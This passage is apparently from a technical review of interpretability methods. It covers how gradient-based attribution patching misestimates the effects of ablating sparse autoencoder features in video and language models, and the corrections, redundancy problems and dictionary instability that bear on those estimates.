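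For these cases, AtP* includes a second correction called GradDrop. It repeats the backward pass once for every layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer's contribution. Blocking the layer responsible for the −0.99 leaves an estimate of 1.00, while blocking any other layer leaves 0.01. The method adds up the sizes of these estimates and divides by one less than the number of layers, because blocking a neuron's own layer always gives that neuron an estimate of zero. With 12 layers, the score here is

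$$\frac{11 \times 0.01 + 1.00}{11} \approx 0.10$$

The close match with the true effect is a coincidence, but the feature is no longer near the bottom of the ranking. Kramár and colleagues average absolute values, so the final score does not show whether the feature supports the class.

To check that cancellation was the cause, direct and total effects were compared for the three neurons whose estimates GradDrop improved most. For two of them, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation there must have been between indirect routes.

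GradDrop takes one backward pass per layer, or roughly half that if the software reuses intermediate results. With an SAE partway up a video model, only the blocks above it need to be dropped. GradDrop helps less when a study averages over many inputs, because the routes seldom cancel in the same way on each one. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend the full AtP* for a single pair of prompts. For averages over many prompts, they recommend only the attention correction for attention components and plain attribution patching for neurons.

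### Checking for missed features

Ablating the top-ranked features quickly reveals scores that are too high. Scores that are too low are harder to catch, because those features don't get tested. Kramár and colleagues provide a statistical check that bounds how large the missed effects could be.

After testing the top-ranked components, the experimenter patches random groups of the remaining ones and records the change in the output. If the groups containing a certain feature lower the logit by 0.35 on average and the other groups lower it by 0.30, the feature's estimated effect is 0.05. Each component belongs to some of the groups, so one set of runs gives an estimate for every remaining feature.

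The next step is a statistical test of whether the feature's true effect could be larger than some threshold. Repeating the test with different thresholds gives the smallest limit that the data support for all the remaining features at a given confidence level, such as 99%. More runs give a tighter limit. One demonstration bounded the effects of all components outside the top 1,024.

The check assumes that the effects of the features in a group roughly add up. Redundancy can violate this assumption, because removing several features that carry the same evidence may have a far larger effect than removing each alone. But the check does not use a gradient, so saturation and cancellation in the original scores do not affect its result.

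### Normalisation

When a later layer normalises a token, removing a feature takes away the feature's direction and also changes the number that divides the rest of the token.

A vector with two coordinates is enough to show the problem. Let one feature set the first coordinate to 8 and another set the second to 6, so the vector's length is 10. Suppose the network divides the vector by its length and the logit is ten times the first coordinate of the result:

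$$L = \frac{10\,x_1}{\sqrt{x_1^2 + x_2^2}} = 8$$

| | First feature (8) | Second feature (6) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times activation | 2.88 | −2.88 |
| The same, with the divisor held fixed | 8 | 0 |
| Actual contribution under ablation | 8 | −2 |

Removing the first feature lowers the logit from 8 to 0, but the gradient estimate of this drop is only 2.88. The estimate is too small because raising the coordinate also raises the divisor, which cancels most of the slope. Removing the second feature shrinks the divisor from 10 to 8 and raises the logit from 8 to 10, so that feature's contribution is −2.

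Holding the divisor fixed during the backward pass gives the first feature the right score but misses the second feature's effect entirely. Nanda recommended this change for patching large parts of the network, since the original and replacement vectors usually have similar lengths even when they point in different directions. Kramár and colleagues think it is likely to help but did not test it. By the same reasoning, it suits patching between two clips better than zero-ablating a very active background feature, because that ablation can shorten the vector considerably.

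The plain gradient scores in the table add up to zero because doubling the whole vector doesn't change its normalised value, so the gradient along the vector is zero. In any classifier that normalises the last layer just before the final linear map, the contributions of the features, the SAE's bias and the reconstruction error will likewise add up to almost exactly zero, however large the logit is.

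For such a last layer, neither approximation is needed. Only the normalisation and a linear map remain, so a few dot products per feature give the new divisor and the exact result of each ablation. Approximations are needed in earlier layers, where more blocks lie between the feature and the logit.

### Changing the backward rules

Holding a divisor fixed alters the backward pass so that it no longer computes a true gradient. Several methods make changes like this throughout the network, and they use about as much compute as an ordinary backward pass.

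Many of these corrections derive from layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a score backwards from the output and divides it among the inputs at each step. A common rule replaces the slope of an activation function with the ratio of its output to its input. GELU, the usual activation function in vision transformers, shows why this can help. At an input of −0.75, its output is −0.170, but its slope is only 0.0008 because the curve is almost at its lowest point. Gradient times input therefore gives −0.0006. The ratio is 0.227, and multiplying it by the input gives −0.170, which is exactly what setting the input to zero would remove.

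The rule is exact only for that one step, and only if the input goes all the way to zero. A sparse feature usually supplies a small part of the input to many activation functions, so removing it changes each input only slightly. The ordinary slope may then be the better choice.

AttnLRP extends this approach to attention. In Han and colleagues' comparison, it succeeded at tracing features back to image patches, which is a different task from predicting the effect of an ablation. RelP (relevance patching) replaces the gradients in attribution patching with propagation rules of this kind. It was designed for finding circuits in language models.

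GIM alters the softmax gradient. When attention to one token falls, the softmax shifts the weight to other tokens. If those tokens hold similar information, they partly compensate, so the gradient for the first token is small. GIM removes the part of the gradient that represents this compensation to reveal components that would matter more without it.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, tested how well GIM predicts the real effects of patching single attention heads. They measured the error on the five heads with the largest real effects, as a percentage of the range of effects. GIM did significantly worse than the plain gradient on 12 of 13 tasks. With GPT-2 on a task like Nanda's John-and-Mary example, GIM's error was 55%, compared with 18% for the plain gradient. This makes sense, because the compensation does happen when a single head is patched.

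In a smaller comparison covering heads in general on Pythia-410M, GIM lowered the error from 4.4% to 2.6%. Its value therefore depends on whether one is studying typical components or the most important ones. Zhang and Wang also point out that GIM's designers aimed to find faithful circuits, where a component can deserve a high score even if other components would compensate for its removal.

### Estimating the curvature

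The corrections so far each target a particular operation. Zhang and Wang instead calculate the largest term that the linear estimate leaves out, whichever layers cause it. If an edit moves the activation by $\delta$, its real effect is

$$\Delta = \underbrace{g \cdot \delta}_{\text{linear estimate}} + \underbrace{\tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\,\delta}_{\text{curvature}} + \Phi$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how fast the gradient changes as the activation moves. The remainder $\Phi$ shrinks with the cube of the edit's size if the network is smooth along the path. For a sparse feature, $\delta = (f'_i - f_i)\,d_i$, so halving the edit halves the linear estimate and quarters the curvature term.

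The software can compute the curvature term without building the Hessian, which has 768 × 768 entries even for a single VideoMAE token. It first computes the gradient $g$ in a way that allows further differentiation, then backpropagates the scalar $g \cdot \delta$ to get the Hessian-vector product $H\delta$. The dot product of $H\delta$ with $\delta$ gives the curvature term. The whole procedure takes about three times as much compute as one backward pass.

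In the earlier example, where the output equals $x^2/4$, setting an activation of 2 to zero changes the output by −1, but the gradient estimate is −2. The second derivative is 0.5, so the correction is ½ × 2² × 0.5 = 1, and the corrected estimate is exactly −1.

The same calculation gives a warning sign. Zhang and Wang define a reliability score as the size of the curvature term divided by the size of the linear estimate:

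$$\tilde R = \frac{|\delta^\top H\,\delta|}{2\,|g\cdot\delta|}$$

Despite the score's name, a high value means the estimate is unreliable. The score is 0.5 for the quadratic. For the saturated sigmoid it is 3.0, because the missing curvature term is three times the original estimate. The correction still falls far short for the sigmoid, because the curve bends much more sharply further along the path than at the start.

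For larger edits, splitting the path into $K$ steps and applying the correction at each one reduces the bound on the remaining error by a factor of $K^2$.

| Method | Estimated effect of removing the feature |
|---|---|
| Gradient at the original activation | 0.015 |
| One curvature correction | 0.059 |
| Gradient at the midpoint | 0.271 |
| Five curvature-corrected steps | 0.488 |
| Integrated gradients, ten midpoints | 0.498 |
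| Actual effect | 0.498 |

### Where the curvature comes from

A simpler remedy would be to correct only for the component's own activation function. Zhang and Wang tested this on neurons in three families of language models. The curvature of the output with respect to a neuron's input was 2 to 66 times the curvature of the neuron's activation function, and the correlation between the two was only 0.04. The correction produced errors above 750%, far worse than making no correction.

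Changing a sparse feature moves the activation along a straight line, so there is no local curvature to measure. All of the curvature arises in the layers above, which means the linear estimate's error cannot be measured at the feature's own layer.

Curvature also varies with depth, at least in some models. In GPT-2, the researchers estimated how quickly the Hessian changes along the path, which controls the size of the remainder. The typical value fell from 0.065 in the first layer to 0.0001 in the last, which agrees with the difficulty Marks and colleagues had in early layers. Gemma-2-2B showed no such trend.

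### How much the curvature correction helps

Across all attention heads, one correction reduced the typical relative error by 72% to 90%, depending on the model. Results for the five most important heads were more mixed. The next table gives the errors for these five heads on several tasks, with integrated gradients applied to one head at a time.

| Model and task | Plain gradient | One correction | Five steps | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
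|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, completing a name | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, completing a name | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | Not run |
| Pythia-410M, completing a name | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B, recalling a fact | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |

On Pythia-410M, the edits were so large that a single correction overshot and doubled the error. Taking five steps removed the added error, but the result was only slightly more accurate than the plain gradient. On factual questions, every method left an error of about 40%.

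Curvature may not explain all of the remaining error. Integrated gradients for one head should converge on the real effect as the number of steps increases, yet on Pythia-410M the error was 17.3% with 10 steps and 18.5% with 35. There could be another cause, such as a difference between the path the method followed and the patch the researchers measured.

One head in GPT-2 had a real effect of 0.765, the seventh largest, but the plain gradient estimated it at 0.174 and ranked the head 27th. The reliability score of 1.32 correctly marked this estimate as suspect. One correction raised the estimate to 0.404, still only about half the real effect, and moved the head up to 12th, where it was no longer easy to overlook.

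The warning is less precise in general. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of those had errors that large.

Zhang and Wang also tested sparse features, using SAEs at two layers of GPT-2. About 2,500 features per layer had a measurable effect on the name-completion task. The plain gradient estimates had a correlation of 0.9999 with the real effects at layer 5 and 0.9996 at layer 9, and the curvature correction reduced the remaining error by 82% and 86%. The plain gradient was probably more accurate for sparse features than for attention heads because patching one feature changes the activation much less than patching a whole head.

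That result is much better than the R squared of 0.27 from 2023, but it comes from one small model and one task. Guo and colleagues found correlations of about 0.6 for ablations in two larger models, so sparse features do not guarantee such accuracy. Removing a table-top feature from hundreds of video tokens at once is also a large edit, even if each token changes only a little.

### One correction for many features

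For a single feature, a curvature correction is not worth the compute. Ablating the feature gives the exact answer and takes only one forward pass, which is less compute than a Hessian-vector product. The reliability score does not change this, because its numerator already contains the correction. The correction saves compute only if one Hessian-vector product can correct many features at once.

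Zhang and Wang describe computing this correction by editing all components together and taking each one's share of the joint Hessian-vector product. But those shares include interactions between components. In the earlier example, where the logit is the product of a hand feature and a motion feature, the linear estimate for removing the hand is −6, which is exactly right. The joint Hessian-vector product would add a correction of +3, giving −3, which is wrong. Integrated gradients have the same problem when all the features move together.

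To avoid this problem, the software reverses the edit for a random half of the features, computes the product, restores each feature's sign in the result, and averages over several random choices. A feature's own curvature is the same each time, while its interactions with other features change sign and tend to cancel. In the example, the correction is +3 when the two signs agree and −3 when they differ, which averages to the correct value of zero. With thousands of interacting features, the average could need many repetitions.

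*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) uses random estimates of this kind only for comparison. Its main method, Guided-AP, relies on real patches and reuses the errors they reveal.

On a single prompt, the errors of many components tend to have the same sign. Guided-AP patches a small sample of components with high, middling and low scores, takes the median difference between the real and estimated effects, and adds it to all the estimates it has not checked. It uses its remaining measurements to patch the top-ranked components. With 256 measurements per layer of Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same compute to patch only the top-ranked components.

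A component's error is often similar across prompts. Zhang and colleagues measured each attention head's average error on a few prompts and used it to correct the head's estimated average effect on new ones. For factual questions, this cut the error of the averages by 75% to 79% without any patches on the new prompts. Using the effects measured on the first few prompts as the averages was 6 to 15 times worse, so a small sample gives a better estimate of a component's error than of its effect.

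This second version looks promising for video, where a study often scores the same features on many clips of one class. The experimenter could ablate each leading feature on a few clips and correct its average score on the others. The correction helps if it has the same sign as the feature's true average error and is less than twice that error's size. A single shift for all features is riskier with an SAE, because it would add error if applied to the thousands of inactive features, whose zero ablation has no effect.

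### When the encoder has to run again

The scores so far do not involve the SAE's encoder. The encoder matters when someone changes an earlier layer or the pixels and wants to know how a later layer's features respond. Marks and colleagues face this problem when they link features across layers by multiplying slopes, as the residual replacement model does.

The encoder's ReLU can make the slope between two features too large or too small. Suppose a change in an earlier feature raises the input to a later feature's ReLU by 1.0.

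| Input to the ReLU | Change in the feature, by gradient | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| From 0.5 to 1.5 | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| From −0.5 to 0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| From 0.5 to −0.5 (the opposite edit) | −1.0 | −0.5 |

Integrated gradients fix the errors in this table. In the second and third rows, the slope is 0 for half of the path and 1 for the other half, so it averages 0.5.

A TopK encoder is harder to deal with. For example, a small one might keep two features and have inputs of 5.0, 3.0 and 2.9. If an edit lowers the second input to 2.8, the third feature replaces the second, so the second feature's activation falls from 3.0 to 0 and the third's rises from 0 to 2.9. The gradient treats the chosen set as fixed, so the linear estimate is a fall of 0.2 for the second feature and no change for the third.

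Averaging gradients at more points along the path does not help. The set of chosen features is constant on either side of the switch, and the activations jump at the switch, so there is no finite slope to average. A curvature correction fails for the same reason. JumpReLU encoders, which set activations below a threshold to zero, have the same problem whenever a feature crosses the threshold.

The practical solution resembles the AtP* correction for attention. The experimenter makes the earlier change, runs the network up to the SAE, encodes the new activation, and uses the gradient only from there to the output. This takes a partial forward pass for each earlier change.

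A switch changes which features appear to carry the effect more than it changes the effect itself. The classifier receives the whole activation, however the SAE divides it among features. If two similar features swap places, their own activations change a lot, but the whole activation may hardly change. In video, where TopK features can flicker between frames, an explanation that follows links between layers could therefore show one continuous cause as different features in neighbouring frames.

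Zhang and Wang acknowledge that encoders add another source of curvature and leave measuring its size to future work. Their GPT-2 experiment showed that the gradient can be accurate for sparse features, but they did not measure the encoder's contribution separately.

### Choosing a correction

The table compares the corrections for an SAE at one layer.

| Method | Error it repairs | Compute per clip | Main weakness |
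|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | None | One backward pass | Assumes a constant slope |
| Integrated gradients, all features together | Saturation along the shared path | About ten forward and backward passes | Mixes in interactions between features |
| AtP*, attention correction | Saturated attention | Under two extra forward passes for queries and keys, more for sparse features | Leaves later layers linear |
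| AtP*, GradDrop | Cancelling paths | One backward pass per layer | Loses the sign |
| Fixed divisor | Slope lost to normalisation | One backward pass | Misses real changes in the divisor |
| AttnLRP, RelP | Misleading slopes at particular operations | About one backward pass | No longer a true gradient |
| GIM | Compensation within attention | About one backward pass | Poor at predicting single patches of the top heads |
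| Curvature correction | Largest term missing from the linear estimate | About three backward passes per product | Overshoots on large edits |
| Guided-AP | Errors that many estimates share | One forward pass per measurement | Needs errors that recur |
| Real ablation | All of them | One forward pass per feature | Too slow for every feature |

Combining methods can take far less compute than exhaustive ablation. For one layer of VideoMAE, a plain gradient and a ten-step joint path take about as much compute as 33 forward passes, counting each backward pass as two. Features that score highly by either method become candidates, and another 500 passes could test the leading candidates and some random groups of the remaining features. The total is less than 1% of the 63,500 passes needed to ablate every active feature at every token.

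## When removing one feature gives the wrong answer

All the corrections so far are meant to predict the effect of ablating one feature. An experimenter could run the ablation instead, but the result could still be misleading.

### Two features with the same evidence

Suppose a classifier can recognise a left-to-right push from the motion of the hand or from the motion of the cup, and either is enough. Let $a$ and $b$ be the activations of the two features, both equal to 1, and let the output be

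$$L = \min(1,\; a + b)$$

The sum is 2, which is more than enough for an output of 1. Removing either the hand feature or the cup feature lowers the sum to 1, but the output stays at 1. Removing both lowers the output to 0.

The gradient gives each feature a score of zero, because a small change in either one leaves the sum above 1. Zero is exactly the effect of ablating either feature alone. Integrated gradients also give zero when only one feature moves. When both features rise together from zero, the output rises until they are halfway and then stays flat. The gradient for each feature is therefore 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so each scores 0.5.

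Edin, Christensen and colleagues compare this situation to Pearl's analogy of a firing squad in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025). Two soldiers fire and either shot would kill, so holding back one soldier would not save the prisoner. Testing the soldiers one at a time would therefore miss both causes. Mueller argues in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) that interventions on neural networks will systematically miss causes of this kind.

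The next table compares the redundant case with two others. In all three, the output is 1 when both features are active and 0 when neither is.

| | Either is enough: min(1, a + b) | They add: (a + b)/2 | Both must be present: a × b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop on removing one feature | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Rise on adding one feature to neither | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Drop on removing both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients, both moving together | 0.5 each | 0.5 each | 0.5 each |

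We can't say how important the hand feature is until we specify the intervention. In the redundant case, the hand feature is unnecessary while the cup feature is present, sufficient on its own, and responsible for half of the output if we divide the credit equally. That value of 0.5 is the same in all three columns, so it doesn't distinguish between them.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, call the three cases OR, ADDER and AND gates. The OR gates they found in GPT-2 small almost always joined components that earlier researchers had assigned the same function.

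The compensation within attention that GIM removes from the gradient is also redundancy, between tokens instead of features. In an example from Edin and colleagues, who designed GIM, a token divides its attention equally between two others that both hold the value 1, so removing either one's attention score leaves the result at 1. The gradient vanishes too. With attention weights $\alpha_k$, and $r_k$ for the output's sensitivity to each weight, the slope with respect to the score $u_j$ is

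$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial u_j} = \alpha_j \sum_{k \neq j} \alpha_k\,(r_j - r_k)$$

Tokens that hold the same information have the same sensitivity, so their differences are zero. Video probably has many such tokens, because neighbouring frames are often nearly identical. A hand feature could score close to zero at every token and still have a large effect when ablated throughout the clip.

Experiments on sparse features are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) reports that removing random control features one at a time from Gemma-2-2B left at least 99.96% of the measured output intact. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026), removing nine features together cut a language model's accuracy on one task from 100% to 18.4%, while removing similarly active random sets left it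 at 93.6%. But the researchers chose those nine for their link to the task, and we would need to remove each one alone to know how redundant they were. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that none of the single-feature removals changed an image classifier's predictions.

The evidence from video is even weaker. Dokme and Vishwanath describe their features as moderately redundant because removing the 50 most heavily weighted ones lowered a probe's accuracy only from 19.1% to 16.3%. But they removed the features from the probe's input, so the result is only weak evidence about redundancy inside the video model.

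### Later layers that compensate

In other cases, redundancy appears only after the ablation. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and might have explained the compensation.

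The best-studied case is a task like Nanda's John-and-Mary example, also in GPT-2 small. Three attention heads, the parallel units within an attention layer, help write "Mary" to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that ablating all three changes the lead of "Mary" over "John" by only 0.28, from 2.57. Eight backup heads make up for most of the loss. Ablating the three heads and the eight backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

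*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), by Rushing and Nanda, measured compensation for the removal of single attention heads across a broad sample of text and found it widespread but imperfect and noisy. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the circuit that distinguishes living things from objects in four language models, searched for a backup, and found almost nothing. That search could have missed a backup spread over many weak connections.

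Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute that the later components react to the damage at all. They asked four language models whether statements were true, and found one or two neurons in each that carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. They then weakened the signal in these neurons step by step. If $\lambda$ is 1 for the original signal, 0 for no signal and −1 for the signal of the opposite answer, the contribution of a later component $r$ was close to a straight line:

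$$E_r(\lambda) = own_r + \gamma_r\,\lambda$$

If a component had switched on only after an ablation, its activity would have stayed flat and then jumped. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. These 52 already counteracted the verdict in the undamaged model, and ablation only removed what they were counteracting. The researchers picked the 81 because they were linked to words about truth and falsity, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere.

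Suppose a feature adds 1.0 to a logit directly, and a counterweight that scales with the feature subtracts 0.4. The gradient includes the counterweight, so the gradient score and actual ablation both give 0.6.

Ablation can understate a feature's contribution when a backup becomes active only after the feature is removed. Suppose a feature has activation $a = 1.2$ and adds that amount to the logit, while a backup adds $\max(0,\,1-a)$, which is initially zero. Removing the feature activates the backup, so the logit falls only from 1.2 to 1.0. The gradient score is 1.2, six times the ablation effect. Integrated gradients for this feature alone correctly give the ablation effect of 0.2, but would therefore lower the ranking of a feature that supplied the entire logit in the intact network. A large gap between a gradient score and an ablation effect thus doesn't always mean that the gradient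 score is wrong.

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) measures such interactions by patching, comparing the effect of removing a head's information from a normal run with the effect of restoring it to a corrupted run. In the redundant example, removal has an effect of 0 and restoration an effect of 1, so the interaction is −1. For the strongest of GPT-2's three name-writing heads, restoration had an effect of 2.575 and removal only 0.294, which dropped it from first place to twelfth.

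They also show that the interaction grows with the distance between the two inputs and with the curvature of the later layers. When the prompts differed by one word, singular against plural, removal and restoration ranked the heads almost identically (correlation 0.996). When the prompts for the John-and-Mary task used unrelated names, the correlation was 0.509, and in the larger GPT-2 medium it was 0.15. By the same argument, removal and restoration should agree better on closely matched clips than on clips of different scenes. But a close match can also hide features. When both prompts contained a repeated name, four heads that detect repeated names would have dropped out of the top 26, because removing them would have changed nothing.

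### Removing features together

The obvious way to handle redundancy is to remove features together, but testing every combination of two takes a long time. One VideoMAE clip has about 63,500 active feature-token pairs, which gives about two billion combinations, or 233 days of testing at a hundred passes a second. Ablating each feature at all its tokens at once reduces this to 18.9 million combinations, or about 52 hours per clip, but still misses redundant groups of three.

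Restricting the test to the top 50 features leaves only 1,225 pairs, but it misses perfectly redundant features, which score zero and so don't make the top 50. Integrated gradients with all features moving together are a better way to choose candidates, because they give redundant features nonzero scores, as with the hand and the cup, which got 0.5 each. This same property makes them poor at predicting single ablations.

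Gong and colleagues first remove a known set of components, then measure how much each remaining component's ablation effect grows. This takes two passes per candidate plus two shared passes, or about 127,000 for the VideoMAE clip. They also prove that no score based only on each component's activation, slope and single ablation effect in the undamaged network can always find dormant backups. In the hand-and-cup example, a third feature with activation 1 that does not affect the output would have a slope and an ablation effect of zero, just like the other two, so such a score could not distinguish it from them.

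Each method was scored by how well it separated GPT-2's eight backup heads from the other heads, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Single ablation scored 0.603, ordinary attribution patching 0.650, the corrected method AtP* 0.665, and the paper's two-state comparison 0.941. The two-state score fell to about 0.40 when three other heads were removed instead, even though removing them did similar damage, so the backups were specific to the original three.

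Their least compute-intensive variant may be the most useful for sparse features. It compares the AtP* scores before and after the removal, and it reached 0.938 without ablating each candidate. One could do the same in a video model by ablating a leading feature, running a second backward pass, and looking for features whose scores have grown. In the redundant example, once the hand feature is gone, the output falls one for one with the cup feature. It is hard to know what to remove first, because neither feature stands out at the start.

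Chen and colleagues combine removal and restoration, so they don't need a starting set. With gradients, this means taking one in the original run and another in the comparison run. For the three columns of the earlier table, the slopes are 0, 0.5 and 1 in the original state, and 1, 0.5 and 0 with both features at zero, so two backward passes distinguish the three cases. In GPT-2 small, circuits found this way were more complete than those found by removal alone and reproduced the model's output about as well. Real features will seldom have slopes this tidy, and how the method classifies them depends on the number of connections kept in each direction.

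The random groups that Kramár and colleagues remove to check for missed features can also expose redundancy if the groups are large. If each group contains a random half of the features, half of the groups that contain the hand also contain the cup. Removing a group that contains the hand then causes a loss of 0.5 on average, and removing any other group causes no loss, so the hand's estimated effect is 0.5. With groups of only 1% of the features, the estimate falls to 0.01. But removing large groups also does more damage to everything else.

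Removing a large group can even do less damage than removing part of it. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that replacing the 26 heads of the John-and-Mary circuit lowered the correct name's lead by 4.75, but replacing all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads helped the correct answer when the circuit was intact but favoured the wrong one once the circuit had been replaced.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, average a feature's effect over every order in which features could be added. In the redundant case, the hand contributes 1 if it comes before the cup and 0 if it comes after, so its value is 0.5. Each feature in the other two columns also gets 0.5. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) analyzes the same game with two identical models as the players and concludes that Shapley values cannot reveal redundancy. *InstaSHAP* (2025)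 traces the general problem to Shapley values splitting each interaction evenly among its members, whether those members duplicate or depend on one another.

The calculation also takes a lot of compute. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) notes that an exact calculation requires every subset of features, and the 40 active features at a single VideoMAE token have about 1.1 trillion subsets. Sampling random orders is feasible, but one order for the whole clip takes as many passes as ablating every feature once.

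*MinShap* (2026) adapts Shapley values to redundancy by assuming that a feature that adds nothing to a small set will add nothing to a larger one. This assumption holds for the hand and cup when either is enough, but fails when both are needed, because the cup adds nothing alone but does contribute once the hand is present.

### Evidence outside the dictionary

Joint ablation, which Tiwari and colleagues perform on selected sets of features, leaves the reconstruction error in place even if an experimenter subtracts every feature at a token. If the error carries the same evidence about direction as the motion feature, removing that feature will have little effect, and the experimenter won't be able to find out why by ablating any combination of other features. The experiment therefore has to include the error as a component that the experimenter can remove.

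The separate error score described earlier, $g_t \cdot e_t$, treats the error at each token as such a component, or node. An experimenter can also subtract $e_t$, alone or together with selected features. If removing both had a much larger effect than the sum of their separate effects, that would suggest that the dictionary has captured only part of some evidence and left a duplicate in the error. The error node shows where unexplained evidence is, but not what it represents. Its direction changes from token to token, so collecting the clips where it is largest does not reveal a concept as it might for a feature.

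Results from image models suggest that the error can be much smaller than in the video models described earlier. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026, a different Li from the one who wrote the video study) trained dictionaries for DINOv2 and SigLIP that left 4.5% to 10.5% of the variance unexplained, compared with 41% for the fine-tuned VideoMAE. As before, unexplained variance alone does not measure how much evidence the error carries.

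Scoring the error does not guarantee that the features will explain anything, either. In a LessWrong post, David describes an attempt to use the circuit method of Marks and colleagues to explain individual predictions by GPT-2 small. The top-ranked feature promoted the token that the model predicted for only two of the five prompts examined. After "The biggest name in basketball is Michael", for instance, the model gave "Jordan" a probability of 81%, but the top feature promoted surnames that can follow "Michael" in general.

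The links between layers were even less helpful. For the two successful features (a closing parenthesis and the word "question"), two of the three strongest upstream features had no clear meaning and the third represented casual exclamations. David concluded that features trained on one layer at a time cannot be combined into a full explanation, and that dictionaries spanning several layers are probably necessary.

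Five prompts on a small model are weak grounds for such a general conclusion. The test also concerned whether a person could understand the graph, not how much evidence was in the error. Ablating features with a clear interpretation did have sensible effects. The result is a better argument against long chains of features than against scoring one layer.

### One concept, several features

A dictionary can represent a concept well but still divide it inconveniently into several specific features instead of one general feature, which is called feature splitting. A small dictionary might have one feature for hands, while a larger one has separate features for bare hands, gloved hands and hands seen from above.

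The scores of similar features depend on whether the features are active together. If three hand features are active at the same token and share a contribution of 0.6 equally, each scores 0.2, and a table-edge feature that scores 0.25 outranks them all. If only one hand feature is active in each clip, it scores the full 0.6 there, but if each is active in a third of the clips, all three again average 0.2.

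Absorption is harder to notice. A general feature remains in the dictionary but turns off when a more specific one is active, because the specific feature's decoder direction already includes the general one. For example, a "hand gripping a cup" feature may absorb the evidence of a hand in the clips under study. The hand feature then has zero activation and zero contribution, even though the network is using that evidence.

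Scoring features in groups helps with splitting, because contributions at one layer add up. Three related features that score 0.2 each have a group score of 0.6, which one joint ablation can check. Features may belong in the same group if they have similar decoder directions or activate on the same clips. Absorption requires more care, because the specific feature's score combines the contributions of the hand and the grip, and adding scores together can't separate them.

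### Dictionaries that differ between training runs

The division into features also depends on chance. Two SAEs trained on the same activations from different random starting values learn different dictionaries. Li tested how this affects ablation in image models. He trained five SAEs in each of three settings, sampled 128 features from each, and used decoder direction to match every feature to a partner in each of the other four SAEs. He then ablated each feature and its partner separately and compared the changes in the encoder's output. A pair passed if the two changes differed by at most half the size of the change from ablating the original feature.

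| Image model and layer | Dictionary size | Pairs that passed | Features that passed in all four other dictionaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 12% | 50 of 640 |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 41% | 211 of 640 |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 70% | 368 of 640 |

No pair passed when the second dictionary had random decoder directions or when Li shuffled the partners. Dictionary width seems to matter, because a 6,144-feature version at DINOv2's layer 11 had a pass rate of 41%, compared with 70% for the smaller one.

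Splitting explains little of the failure. Li also tried to reproduce each feature's effect with up to eight features from the other dictionary, and at layer 11 the number of successful pairs rose only from 1,790 to 1,795 out of 2,560. A weighted combination of all the features raised it to 1,852.

Pairs of features with similar directions could still fail. At layer 6 of DINOv2, 208 of 512 pairs failed even though both their encoder and decoder directions had a cosine above 0.7. A better predictor was whether the two features added nearly the same vectors to the same tokens. This check misjudged at most 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting and doesn't require running the later layers.

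The same check also works for gradient scores, because two features that add identical vectors have identical scores whatever the gradient is. Before using one feature to explain a video prediction, a researcher could train a second SAE and look for a feature that adds nearly the same vectors.

A feature that fails this check can still matter to the prediction, though its label may apply to only one training run. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) compared language models before and after pruning, which removes some of a model's weights. Features with a close match in the other model's dictionary had almost the same ablation effects as features without one, with a difference of at most 1.2%.

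### States the network never meets

Ablating a feature means replacing its value, and some replacement values put the network in a state that no real clip would produce. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a library for studying models that score text, warns of this problem with patching in general and zero ablation in particular.

The scale of Ahmad and colleagues makes the size of an edit visible. For a feature with activation $f$ in the original clip and $f^*$ in a matched clip of the opposite class, a replacement value $v$ corresponds to

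$$\lambda(v) = \frac{f + f^* - 2v}{f^* - f}$$

Values between 1 and −1 lie between the two clips. Take a hand feature with activation 6 in a rightward push and 4 in the matched leftward push:

| Replacement | Value | λ |
|---|---|---|
| None (original clip) | 6 | +1 |
| Midpoint of the two clips | 5 | 0 |
| Matched clip | 4 | −1 |
| Average over all clips | 1 | −4 |
| Zero | 0 | −5 |
| Value from a random clip | 9 | +4 |

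Zero ablation removes the small difference that separates the two directions, along with everything else the feature was doing. The random clip strengthens the signal, which is the opposite of what an ablation does. Ahmad and colleagues point out that in all these methods the data, not the experimenter, determines the dose, and that pairs with a small contrast get the largest doses. In their models, the response stopped being linear beyond −1.

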